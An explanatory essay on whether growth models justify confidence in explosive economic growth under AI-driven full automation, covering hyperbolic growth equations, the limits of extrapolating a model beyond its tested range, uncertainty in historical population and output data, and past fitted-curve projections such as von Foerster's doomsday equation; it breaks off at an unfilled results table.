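# Extrapolating Growth Models Beyond Their Tested Range: How Much Confidence in Explosive Growth Is Justified

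## What explosive growth means and what it is to extrapolate a growth model

Explosive growth is growth of the world economy by 30% or more a year, about ten times the recent rate. World output has never grown nearly that fast. Forecasters discuss the possibility because several standard growth models, which economists built to explain the past, predict it under full automation, when machines can do all or nearly all economic tasks at a cost competitive with human labour. Much of the debate is about whether and when full automation will arrive. A separate question is how much to trust the models if it does, since nobody has been able to test them against a fully automated economy.

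Growth here means growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an account of research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put GWP at about $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 prices, twice the figure for 2000. Doubling in 19 years is an average of 3.7% growth a year. The International Monetary Fund's latest figures are a little lower, at 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026 (*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, The Korea Times, 2026).

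At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half. Over 25 years, 3% growth roughly doubles the economy, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 700.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another Open Philanthropy study, used the 30% threshold for GWP. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the research institute Epoch AI's review of the arguments, kept the threshold but counted a year only if GWP exceeded 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 91 the next year, that 30% rise would not count, because output would still be below its earlier peak. The definition sets no minimum duration, so it includes a surge of a year or two while machines take over existing work as well as a lasting acceleration.

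### Growth at a constant rate and growth at a rising rate

People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast". Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and it can be slow. In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises over time. One equation covers both cases; Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the plain-language account, writes it in essentially this form:

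growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, y^B is always 1, so the economy grows exponentially at the constant rate s. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. With B = 0.5, for example, an economy that has quadrupled in size grows at twice its former rate.

Take an economy of size 1 that grows at 3% to begin with, and compare B = 0 with B = 0.5. (The equation compounds continuously, so its figures differ slightly from yearly ones.)

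| Size of the economy | Year reached if B = 0 | Year reached if B = 0.5 | Growth rate at that size if B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 46 | 33 | 6% |
| 16 | 92 | 50 | 12% |
| 64 | 139 | 58 | 24% |
| 100 | 154 | 60 | 30% |
| infinite | never | 67 | no finite value |

The last row follows from the way the doublings shorten. With B = 0.5, the economy takes 19.5 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 66.7 years, because that is the sum of 19.5 + 13.8 + 9.8 + …. In general, the economy reaches infinite size y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years after the start, where y₀ is its starting size. This date is finite for any B above 0. With B = 0.1 and the same 3% start, it is 333 years away. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with the size of the economy and the equation reaches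 infinity at a finite date.

Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, rather than with a power of it, growth still overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. The doublings get shorter too slowly to produce a finite date, because the nth takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The finite date therefore depends on the mathematical form the modeller chose, and data showing a rising growth rate are not enough to establish it.

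One can take these equations seriously without believing that output will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and thinks it is legitimate for a model to apply only within a finite domain. In the table, the economy crosses the 30% threshold in year 60, when it is still finite, at 100 times its original size. Someone who rejects the last row could still accept the row above it if the equation holds up to a hundredfold expansion, but it may not hold that far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the same mathematics and observes that frictions in natural systems typically bend growth into an S-shaped curve far short of the infinite point. It adds that the point at which those frictions begin is unknown for the automation of AI research.

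### Fitted curves, causal models and the tested range

A fitted curve is a formula whose constants are chosen to match the recorded data closely. It summarises what happened without explaining why. Roodman gives an example from the coronavirus pandemic. The forecasting group IHME took a hump-shaped curve from the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to American data and projected the rest. The curve did not represent how fast the virus passed from person to person, and it had no term for any difference between how Americans and Italians behaved.

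A causal model does have such terms. In a growth model, the usual inputs are labour, capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and technology, and a production rule determines how much output they produce. Other rules govern how the inputs change. The stock of capital, for instance, rises each year by the amount of output that people invest and falls by the amount of capital that wears out. Capital is therefore an accumulable input, because higher output lets people invest more in it. Davidson distinguishes endogenous inputs like capital, whose growth the model explains, from exogenous inputs, whose growth the modeller takes from outside the model. Labour is often exogenous, with values taken from United Nations population projections.

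The advantage of a causal model is that we can use it to predict what should follow when one of its parts changes. On Davidson's account, before the late nineteenth century more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Then, in the demographic transition, birth rates fell as incomes rose, and more output no longer meant more people. A curve fitted to past GWP doesn't include birth rates, so it would keep accelerating. A model with the population link implies that acceleration should stop soon after the link breaks, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. This match is some evidence for the model, but weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because economists already knew of the steady growth when they wrote such models.

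The two kinds of model sometimes overlap. Roodman points out that the equation with y^B, which looks like pure curve-fitting, is a special case of the standard models that economics students learn, provided technology and labour respond to output as capital does. The equation then represents a mechanism, though a good fit cannot show that it is the right one.

Either kind of model has a tested range: the range of conditions in which someone has compared its predictions with data. A prediction inside that range resembles the cases that earned the model its credit. A prediction outside it relies on the model's form in places where no observation has constrained that form. The standard S-shaped curve, which Ord uses as an illustration, makes the danger easy to see. Its equation is

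growth rate = k × (1 − y/K)

where K is a ceiling on size. While y is below 1% of K, the growth rate stays within 1% of the constant k. No historical series of world output is accurate enough to reveal a discrepancy that small, so a statistician with data from that stretch alone would find plain exponential growth an excellent fit. The forecasts separate only later. At half the ceiling true growth has fallen to half of k, and at the ceiling it is zero, while the exponential forecast continues as before. More data from the early stretch would not have helped much.

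Causal models carry the same risk, because a modeller can leave out an influence that has been negligible so far. Roodman interprets the infinities in his own equations as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside a certain range. He compares his equations to those of classical physics, which become inaccurate near the speed of light. A prediction outside the tested range may still be correct, but it lacks the support of past comparisons, so it has to rest on other reasons to think the mechanism still holds.

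### The worry in both directions

Erdil and Besiroglu apply this point to explosive growth in the first version of their review, from July 2023. They find that growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can substitute for human labour on most or all tasks, and they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. But they call high confidence in it unwarranted, because there are many plausible counterarguments and because the prediction extrapolates models "beyond the regime in which they have been observed to work". They also call low confidence unwarranted, especially if AI with general human-level abilities arrives.

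"Low confidence" is ambiguous. Someone who gives explosive growth a one-in-three chance has low confidence in it but is far from sure that it will not happen. The 2024 revision is clearer, because Erdil and Besiroglu now reject confidence "in explosive growth not occurring". In their introduction, they are also cautious about their own estimate of even odds. That caution concerns how firmly to hold a probability rather than how high it should be. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary on the institute's website, gives another reason for caution, the lack of "watertight models of economic growth", which would apply even inside the tested range.

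The worry about extrapolation also applies to forecasts of steady growth. If machines came to do nearly all work, the economy would be unlike any yet observed, so anyone who set the growth models aside and forecast that GWP would keep growing at 3% would also be extrapolating.

An extrapolation can go outside the tested range in the growth rate, the inputs or the mechanism that connects them, and each case raises different doubts.

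Explosive growth departs from past experience most visibly in the growth rate. Growth of 30% a year is far above anything in the world record, and effects that hardly matter at 3% could matter a great deal at 30%. Suppose a factory takes three years to build. At 3% growth, the economy is 9% larger by the time the factory opens; at 30%, it has more than doubled. A model that treats investment as instantaneous therefore makes a small error at 3% growth but possibly a large one at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a partial precedent in China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and once reached about 15%. They judge that 30%, twice that peak, is not far enough beyond experience to be seriously doubtful. But China could adopt techniques and buy equipment that already existed abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. World growth has also exceeded its earlier range before. On the estimates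 Davidson uses, it first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 3% would have been about as remote to a forecaster in 1400 as 30% is now.

Among the inputs, the doubt is about labour, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe as unique because it is a main driver of production but investment cannot increase it the way it increases machinery or energy supply. Full automation would remove that limit, since a firm that wanted more workers could build or rent them. Modern growth data contain nothing like this. Something loosely similar happened in the centuries before the demographic transition, when output did raise the number of workers, but only through births and only as fast as children grew up.

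The mechanism might also change, so that a model's equations no longer describe how inputs become output, even with the right figures for machine workers. For example, the models assume that research by machines yields new ideas by much the same rule as research by people. They also commonly leave out land and energy, which may have mattered little only because labour was scarcer. Errors of this kind could appear at any growth rate.

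These departures can occur separately. An economy in which machines did most of the work but output grew by 5% a year would have inputs far outside the tested range, but its growth rate would be well within China's experience. A country can also grow at 10% a year with ordinary workers and machines and no new mechanism, so the Chinese precedent eases the doubt about speed but does very little to ease the other two.

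## What the long-run growth record shows and how far it can be trusted

The evidence that world growth has sped up over the long run is a series of estimates reaching back to the start of farming. The table gives Roodman's version, in 1990 dollars. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP ($ billions) | Population growth | GWP growth |
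|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | 1.6 | – | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | 2.0 | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | 78 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | 120 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | 274 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | 741 | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 1870 | 1,276 | $884 | 1,128 | 0.41% | 0.84% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | 2,767 | 0.79% | 2.1% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | 5,318 | 0.93% | 1.8% |
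| 1970 | 3,691 | $3,725 | 13,751 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | 73,640 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

At face value, the GWP growth rate rose about a thousandfold between the first interval and the fastest one, 1950 to 1970. But growth was slower in the first thousand years CE than in the five thousand years before, and it has been slower since 1970 than it was in the previous two decades. Until 1820, GWP grew mainly because population did. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population grew 260-fold while output per person less than doubled.

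In the richest countries, growth in output per person has varied much less. In the United States, it has been fairly steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. This is consistent with the table because total output also depends on population. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person had grown at 1.7% in both decades, growth in total output would have fallen from about 4.6% to 2.4%. World growth has been raised by catch-up growth in countries like China. Roodman treats this boost as temporary because catch-up growth fades as a country approaches the frontier, as it did in Japan.

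### The demographic transition

World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the 1960s and around 1970, and by 2019 it had fallen to 1.1%, although people were richer than ever. In the farming era, higher incomes had meant faster population growth. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that poverty held population down by leading people to delay marriage and have fewer children, and by exposing them to disease and early death. Rising incomes loosened both checks.

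England offers some of the best evidence on how strong this link was, and it shows that population did respond to output, but slowly. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) reconstruct the country's productivity from 1250 to 1870 with a model that includes Malthus's mechanism. In the working-paper version, they estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points a year. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses.

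Economists commonly explain why the transition ended that feedback by saying that richer parents choose to have fewer children and invest more in each. When Roodman wrote, the United Nations expected the slowdown to continue. Even in its high projection from 2019, world population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100.

The demographic transition accounts for much of the recent slowdown in GWP growth. GWP grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1970 and by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Slower population growth explains about 0.7 percentage points of that fall, and slower growth in output per person explains the remaining 0.4 or so.

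### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured world output in 1 CE or 1700, so Roodman calculates each GWP figure by multiplying an estimate of population by an estimate of output per person. Before 1500, the estimates of output per person contain very little information. For 10,000 BCE he uses $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also supplied world averages for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500. For the dates in between, Roodman assumes that output per person rose and fell with population. He acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in his series world output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell.

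Other methods give different estimates of output per person. Maddison's estimates show it falling from $467 to $453 between 1 CE and 1000, while economist Bradford De Long's 1998 formula shows it rising from $404 to $494 over the same period. This disagreement has only a modest effect on early GWP, because nearly all of the growth came from population. A GWP series for the ancient world therefore mostly tracks population, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the population estimates.

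Roodman's population figures up to 1400 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that many of the *Atlas*'s estimates are little more than guesses. For Burma, for example, McEvedy and Jones give population figures back to 400 BCE, but the sources they cite are a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses that began in 1871. They also give figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages, although they write that there are almost no data for that period.

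Guinnane infers from the figures themselves how the two filled the gaps. They often seem to have picked a round growth rate first and worked out the population from it. They gave 35% of all countries the same growth between 1 CE and 1000. In other cases they judged how many people a given type of economy could support, so the population figure reflects an opinion about the economy and is hardly independent evidence of its growth. Guinnane mainly criticizes studies that compare countries, but the problem also affects world totals. Errors in single countries would cancel out if they were independent, but errors that come from applying the same assumed rate to dozens of countries add up.

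Agreement between sources offers less reassurance than it seems to. Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that the scholars who produced them copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Maddison drew on the *Atlas* extensively for the years before 1500. The HYDE database, a set of historical estimates that climate modellers use, attaches much wider error ranges to its population figures: 25% either way for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. (Taken literally, the last range includes a world with no people in it.)

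The series that started much of the modern debate has the same weakness. The economist Michael Kremer used it in a 1993 paper, which argued that growth sped up because larger populations have more ideas. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's estimates to their origin. As far as he could tell, all the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

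An error in the population estimate for 1 CE distorts growth rates more than errors in the other estimates, because 1 CE ends one long interval and begins the next. If the estimate is too low, growth before that date looks too slow and growth after it too fast. In Roodman's table, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% from then until 1500, which looks like a clear acceleration. If the true population in 1 CE was 50% higher, or 252 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within HYDE's range. McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure to a competing estimate partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Using it to find out what curve population followed is therefore circular.

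Roodman checked whether bad early data could have produced his results. He lowered all the GWP figures, by more the older they were, then raised them in the same way. His estimate of B, the exponent that links growth to size, stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is reassuring about a bias that runs smoothly through the whole series, but it doesn't address an error in one pivotal year.

### Continuous acceleration or a few steps

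Even perfect data would leave two ways to read the record. On one reading, the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy ever since farming began, and the industrial revolution was a fast part of that long rise. On the other, the step-change account, growth accelerated in a few separate transitions, with no dependable upward trend in between. Nobody disputes that growth was far faster in 1950 than in 1500, but the two readings differ on the thousands of years before 1500 and on how growth rose afterwards.

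Garfinkel tested the first reading on the older population data. He fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's, with population in place of GWP, to figures starting in 10,000 BCE, and added later dates one at a time. The exponent did not differ significantly from zero, the value for plain exponential growth, until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was significantly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming was starting. Without that interval, it was again not significantly above zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

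He also explains why fitting the whole record at once can't show which reading is right. In a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterward, growth would have jumped once and never accelerated again. But fitting the equation to that world's full history would still give an exponent well above zero, because population was small when growth was slow and large when growth was fast. Kremer's finding that the exponent is close to 1 over the full record is therefore expected on either reading.

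Garfinkel concludes that there is very little evidence of continuous acceleration before industrialization and that a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. This is weaker than finding evidence against continuous acceleration. For the data up to 1700, his confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes both no acceleration and quite strong acceleration. He puts little weight on this result because the underlying data are so poor.

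Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to size, which means B = 1. Roodman's main objection, in his reply, is that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value makes growth hyperbolic. A hundredfold increase in GWP multiplies the growth rate by 100 if B is 1, but only by about 13 if B is 0.55, which is Roodman's own estimate. Evidence that rules out B = 1 could therefore be consistent with B = 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism as completely valid. His regressions also compare B with 0, but that comparison is inconclusive.

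Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the population data between 1 CE and 1500 are too noisy to use. But he thinks discarding them removes only one data point in favour of continuous acceleration, which we should have believed in even without it. His first reason is simplicity. The usual step-change model has three periods of exponential growth, for foraging, farming and industry, so it needs three growth rates and something to determine the two transitions. The continuous equation needs only s and B, plus a description of the random shocks. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost any history better, and each particular setting of those numbers was less likely beforehand, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

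His second reason is that the three-period model, he says, fits the record since 1500 terribly. In the table, GWP growth rises from 0.17% in the five centuries before 1500 to 0.31%, 0.84% and 2.1% in the next three intervals, then dips between 1913 and 1950 before reaching 4.9%. This pattern looks quite different from an abrupt switch between two constant rates.

Garfinkel responds that he never expected a clean switch. Industry spread from country to country over centuries, and potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted population in Europe and China at about the same time, which he regards as something of a fluke. The figures between 1500 and 1800 are also partly guesswork. These points are fair, but they make the step-change account harder to test. If the transition may last 400 years and follow any path, very few records could count against it. Roodman has a related complaint about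 the whole debate, which is that every curve "fits" unless the modeller states how large and persistent the random deviations can be, because any mismatch can be attributed to those deviations. He has applied this standard to his own model. When he fitted it to GWP up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 0.1 to the level that GWP had reached by 1820. He concedes that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

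We can't settle the question from the growth data, so the answer depends largely on other historical evidence. Garfinkel leans towards a step mainly because, so far as he can tell, most prominent economic historians do. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people and comparable technology, made little technical progress in the same period. This is puzzling if larger populations produce faster growth. Modern growth rates also vary enormously for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, apparently because of differences in institutions, and Garfinkel suspects that similar barriers once held back every country.

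Christiano is not persuaded by the British case. He argues that over ten thousand years, a lead of two or three centuries is well within the random variation that a continuous model allows. He also thinks China would probably have industrialised soon after Europe, though Garfinkel cites historians who see no sign of that. Christiano is also suspicious of explanations that list many causes, such as new institutions, new attitudes and new sources of energy. If these changed independently, growth should have risen gradually as each one changed. Garfinkel replies that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some caused others. In the historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made it profitable to replace workers with machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run.

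Gross world product may also show a late, sudden rise even if progress in the leading sector or region began early and was smooth. In the discussion, economic historian Anton Howes points out that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely affected total output, because most of the economy was agriculture. A sector that grows by 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to total growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, and 3 points when it makes up 30%.

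### Newer evidence from England and from archaeology

Better data for the centuries around 1500 would help, and England has some. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity (how much output a given amount of land, labour and capital yields) from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded quantities of the period. The simplest version of their model is

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

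Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much production depends on land. When L falls, each worker has more land to use, so the wage rises even if A stays the same. With α = 0.5, halving the workforce raises the wage by 41%, and restoring the workforce brings the wage back down. If the number of workers and the wage both return to their old levels, productivity hasn't changed.

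This is roughly what happened in England. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. During the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together, which in the equation requires a higher A. The full model, which adds capital and population dynamics, estimates productivity growth of zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

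Growth was absent for three and a half centuries and then started around 1600, which seems to support the step-change account. The fall in α from 0.54 to 0.29 after 1760, as coal and steam replaced firewood and draught animals, also seems to support it. The lower α means that production depended much less on land, and Garfinkel had listed the old dependence on plants for energy among the barriers that industry removed. No single growth equation with fixed constants would represent a change in α, because α describes how inputs become output.

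But the method somewhat favours steps. Bouscasse and colleagues allow average productivity growth to change exactly twice, once in 1810 and once at a date estimated from the data, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as steps. They note in a footnote that the very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 lies within their margin of error. Continuous acceleration predicts so little growth in those centuries that it is difficult to distinguish from none. The theory of continuous acceleration is also about the world economy, of which England was a small part.

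Scholars disagree about past growth even in England, one of the best-documented countries. Bouscasse and colleagues find productivity 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. The economic historian Gregory Clark's earlier series shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors find slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards. If estimates for England differ this much, the world totals for the same centuries deserve little trust at the level of detail the dispute requires.

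For earlier periods, archaeologists estimate population roughly by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. In published graphs of these counts, Garfinkel saw sharp regional spikes, which the archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by flat or falling population. That pattern fits a step-change account. Christiano doubts that such counts can track population through a change in how people lived, since farmers may leave more remains per person than foragers. Garfinkel did no formal statistics on these data and put the chance that they are useless for distinguishing the step-change account from its rival at about one in three.

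### What each reading implies for a further acceleration

If growth has risen with the size of the economy throughout history, then we should expect further acceleration, and the slower growth since 1970 needs explaining. Christiano expects the wait for a significant acceleration to be a small multiple of the time output now takes to double, which would mean decades. He adds that several decades of stagnation make more stagnation more likely, and sums up the historical evidence on a take-off as "maybe, maybe not". The demographic transition is another reason for caution, because if rising population drove the acceleration, it should not resume unless something replaces the extra people.

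The step-change account gives no reason to expect growth to gradually start accelerating again. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) explains that, on this account, growth in the current phase may stay slower than a continuous curve would predict, but a new and much faster phase could begin at some point. Garfinkel reasons that because growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. This estimate rests on two cases, and because it has no deadline, it is of little use for predicting any particular century. Roodman is sympathetic to the idea that growth comes in episodes, but puts significant weight on all of them being in the past. One participant in the discussion suggested this might be because there are only a limited number of transformative inventions, and people have already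 made most of them.

*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker but would survive if the step-change account proved right. The economist Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of separate growth phases, also projected a dramatic acceleration within about a century, although according to the post there is no strong reason for such phases to follow a regular pattern. Growth theory also predicts that full automation would cause explosive growth, and this prediction doesn't depend on history having followed a smooth curve.

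The two readings require different evidence. If growth accelerates continuously, the size of the economy is a reason to expect faster growth, provided the old feedback or a substitute for it is at work. Size alone is not a reason if growth rises in steps, so anyone forecasting another step has to name a cause and show that it could raise growth across the whole economy. Coal and steam are candidates for the cause of the last step.

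## Curves fitted to past growth and how their projections turned out

Researchers have been fitting equations to the long-run growth record for more than sixty years, so we can now check some of their projections against later data. Of the four attempts most relevant to explosive growth, three produced dates or growth rates that we can at least partly check. The fourth, by Michael Kremer, supplied a mechanism that explains why such curves fit and why the first of them failed.

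### A population equation that reached infinity in 2026

Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population gets larger, because its members compete for food and attract predators. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave this way. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the opposite for human beings. People can communicate, so a larger population may cooperate better against nature and grow faster. They wrote this as

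growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. It is the equation with y^B again, with population in place of output and B equal to 1/k. Solving it gives population at any date t:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. Because k is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time the time left before t₀ halves.

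In 1960, 66.87 years were left until t₀. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The table repeats this calculation for later years and compares the results with the population series that Roodman compiled.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% |
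| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +59% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | +205% |

For 2020 the equation gives 27 billion.

For three decades the equation underestimated world population. Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it ahead as late as 1994. On Roodman's figures, the curve overtook the real population at about that time. But the equation's growth rate had diverged from the real one much earlier. In the equation, the rate rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and almost 13% in 2019. The real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. For a quarter of a century after the real rate began to fall, anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the equation's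 projections slightly too low.

A forecast that kept population growing at its average rate for the 1950s would have given 9.1 billion for 2019, which is 19% too high but much closer than the equation's prediction. Nearly all of the equation's error came from the assumption that growth would keep accelerating.

The projection failed because of the demographic transition. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding everyone and thought only deliberate control would stop the acceleration. They estimated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family, for the population to be stable, and mentioned taxes and legislation as ways to achieve this. Fertility did fall by half, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures cited by Roodman.

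It is debatable whether von Foerster and his coauthors meant their doomsday date as a forecast. Their article's subtitle makes it conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Choosing a Friday the 13th also suggests a joke. Yet they wrote that they had considerable confidence that the pattern would hold for at least three more generations. They also wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

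Their other argument for trusting the date was that it lay only 4% beyond the last observation. This is true in calendar years, since 69 is about 4% of 1,958, but the extrapolation was much larger in population and growth rate. By 2019 the curve required a population eight times as large as any in the data, growing several times as fast as any of them had. The 5.5-year margin didn't reflect this, because it measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine t₀ if the equation is correct.

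The curve also fails when extended backwards. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues noticed this and replied that the assumption of communication loses its meaning in the remote past. That is reasonable, but it means the equation holds only under certain conditions, and they could not determine from the data whether those conditions would last until 2026.

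### Kremer's mechanism and his test

The idea that people cooperate better in larger numbers is rather vague. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, replaced it with an economic mechanism. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, reduces that mechanism to two claims: more people have more ideas, and in a Malthusian world the population can grow only as far as technology allows.

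In its simplest form, the model starts from output per person:

output per person = A × (Z/L)^α

As before, A is productivity, L is the number of people, and α measures how much production depends on land, which is fixed in amount. Malthus's mechanism keeps output per person at subsistence. If a better plough raises A by 1%, people are briefly richer, more of their children survive, and L rises until the smaller amount of land per person brings income back to where it began. L has to rise by about 1/α percent, or 2% if α is 0.5, so population grows 1/α times as fast as productivity.

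The second claim concerns where productivity comes from. One person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it, so a single discovery can benefit everybody. If each person has the same small chance of making one, the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of people, or g × L for some constant g. Putting the two together,

growth rate of population = (g/α) × L

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, almost the value that von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

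Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years by measuring how the growth rate between neighbouring dates depended on population size. Roodman quotes two of his estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. The second has a standard error (a measure of the likely sampling error) of 0.11 and comes from data that end in 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide. The result agrees with the theory, but a single jump in growth would also produce a high exponent over the full record, and the early population estimates are poor.

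Kremer's other test is more persuasive in principle because it compares separate societies and doesn't depend on one world curve. Among societies that had no technological contact with one another, he found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. The test is hard to extend, though. Roodman considered fitting his own model to separate regions before 1500 and gave up, because Eurasia dominates the world total and the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain.

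Kremer claimed only that the population growth rate was proportional to population "over most of history". He allowed for the recent slowdown and made no doomsday prediction. If we apply the simple rule after 1960, it fails as badly as von Foerster's. Population was growing at about 1.9% a year in 1960 and had multiplied by 2.5 by 2019, so the rule implies growth of nearly 5% in 2019. The actual rate was 1.1%.

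With a mechanism, we can tell which part failed, which we can't do with a fitted curve that contains only population. Output per person rose far above subsistence and population growth slowed instead of speeding up, so the Malthusian half of the mechanism no longer holds. The slowdown is not evidence against the other half, the claim that more people produce more ideas.

### Roodman's model of random growth

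Kremer fitted a smooth equation and treated the deviations in each interval as independent errors, which becomes a serious weakness if we want to know how likely an explosion is. The effects of real shocks can last beyond one interval. If a plague in 500 CE leaves the economy smaller, and smaller economies grow more slowly, the plague also lowers growth in every later century.

Roodman's model includes this effect. In each short span of time, output Y changes by

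(s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × (length of time) + random shock

The first term is growth from investing output in machines, people and ideas, and it increases more than in proportion to Y if B is above 0. The second term is a constant rate of decay, since δ turns out to be slightly negative. A fourth constant sets the size of the shocks, which are larger in absolute terms for a larger economy. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to model prices that move unpredictably from moment to moment.

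A computer can run the equation forward many times from the same starting point with different random shocks. In some runs, favorable early shocks accumulate and growth accelerates thousands of years earlier than it actually did, while in others growth is still slow in 5000 CE. Because the model gives a distribution of outcomes for each date, we can calculate how probable each observation was, given the one before. Roodman chose the four constants that made the actual sequence of GWP figures most probable, giving the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

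He tried four versions of the data. The last row is the one he mildly prefers.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion | Probability of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
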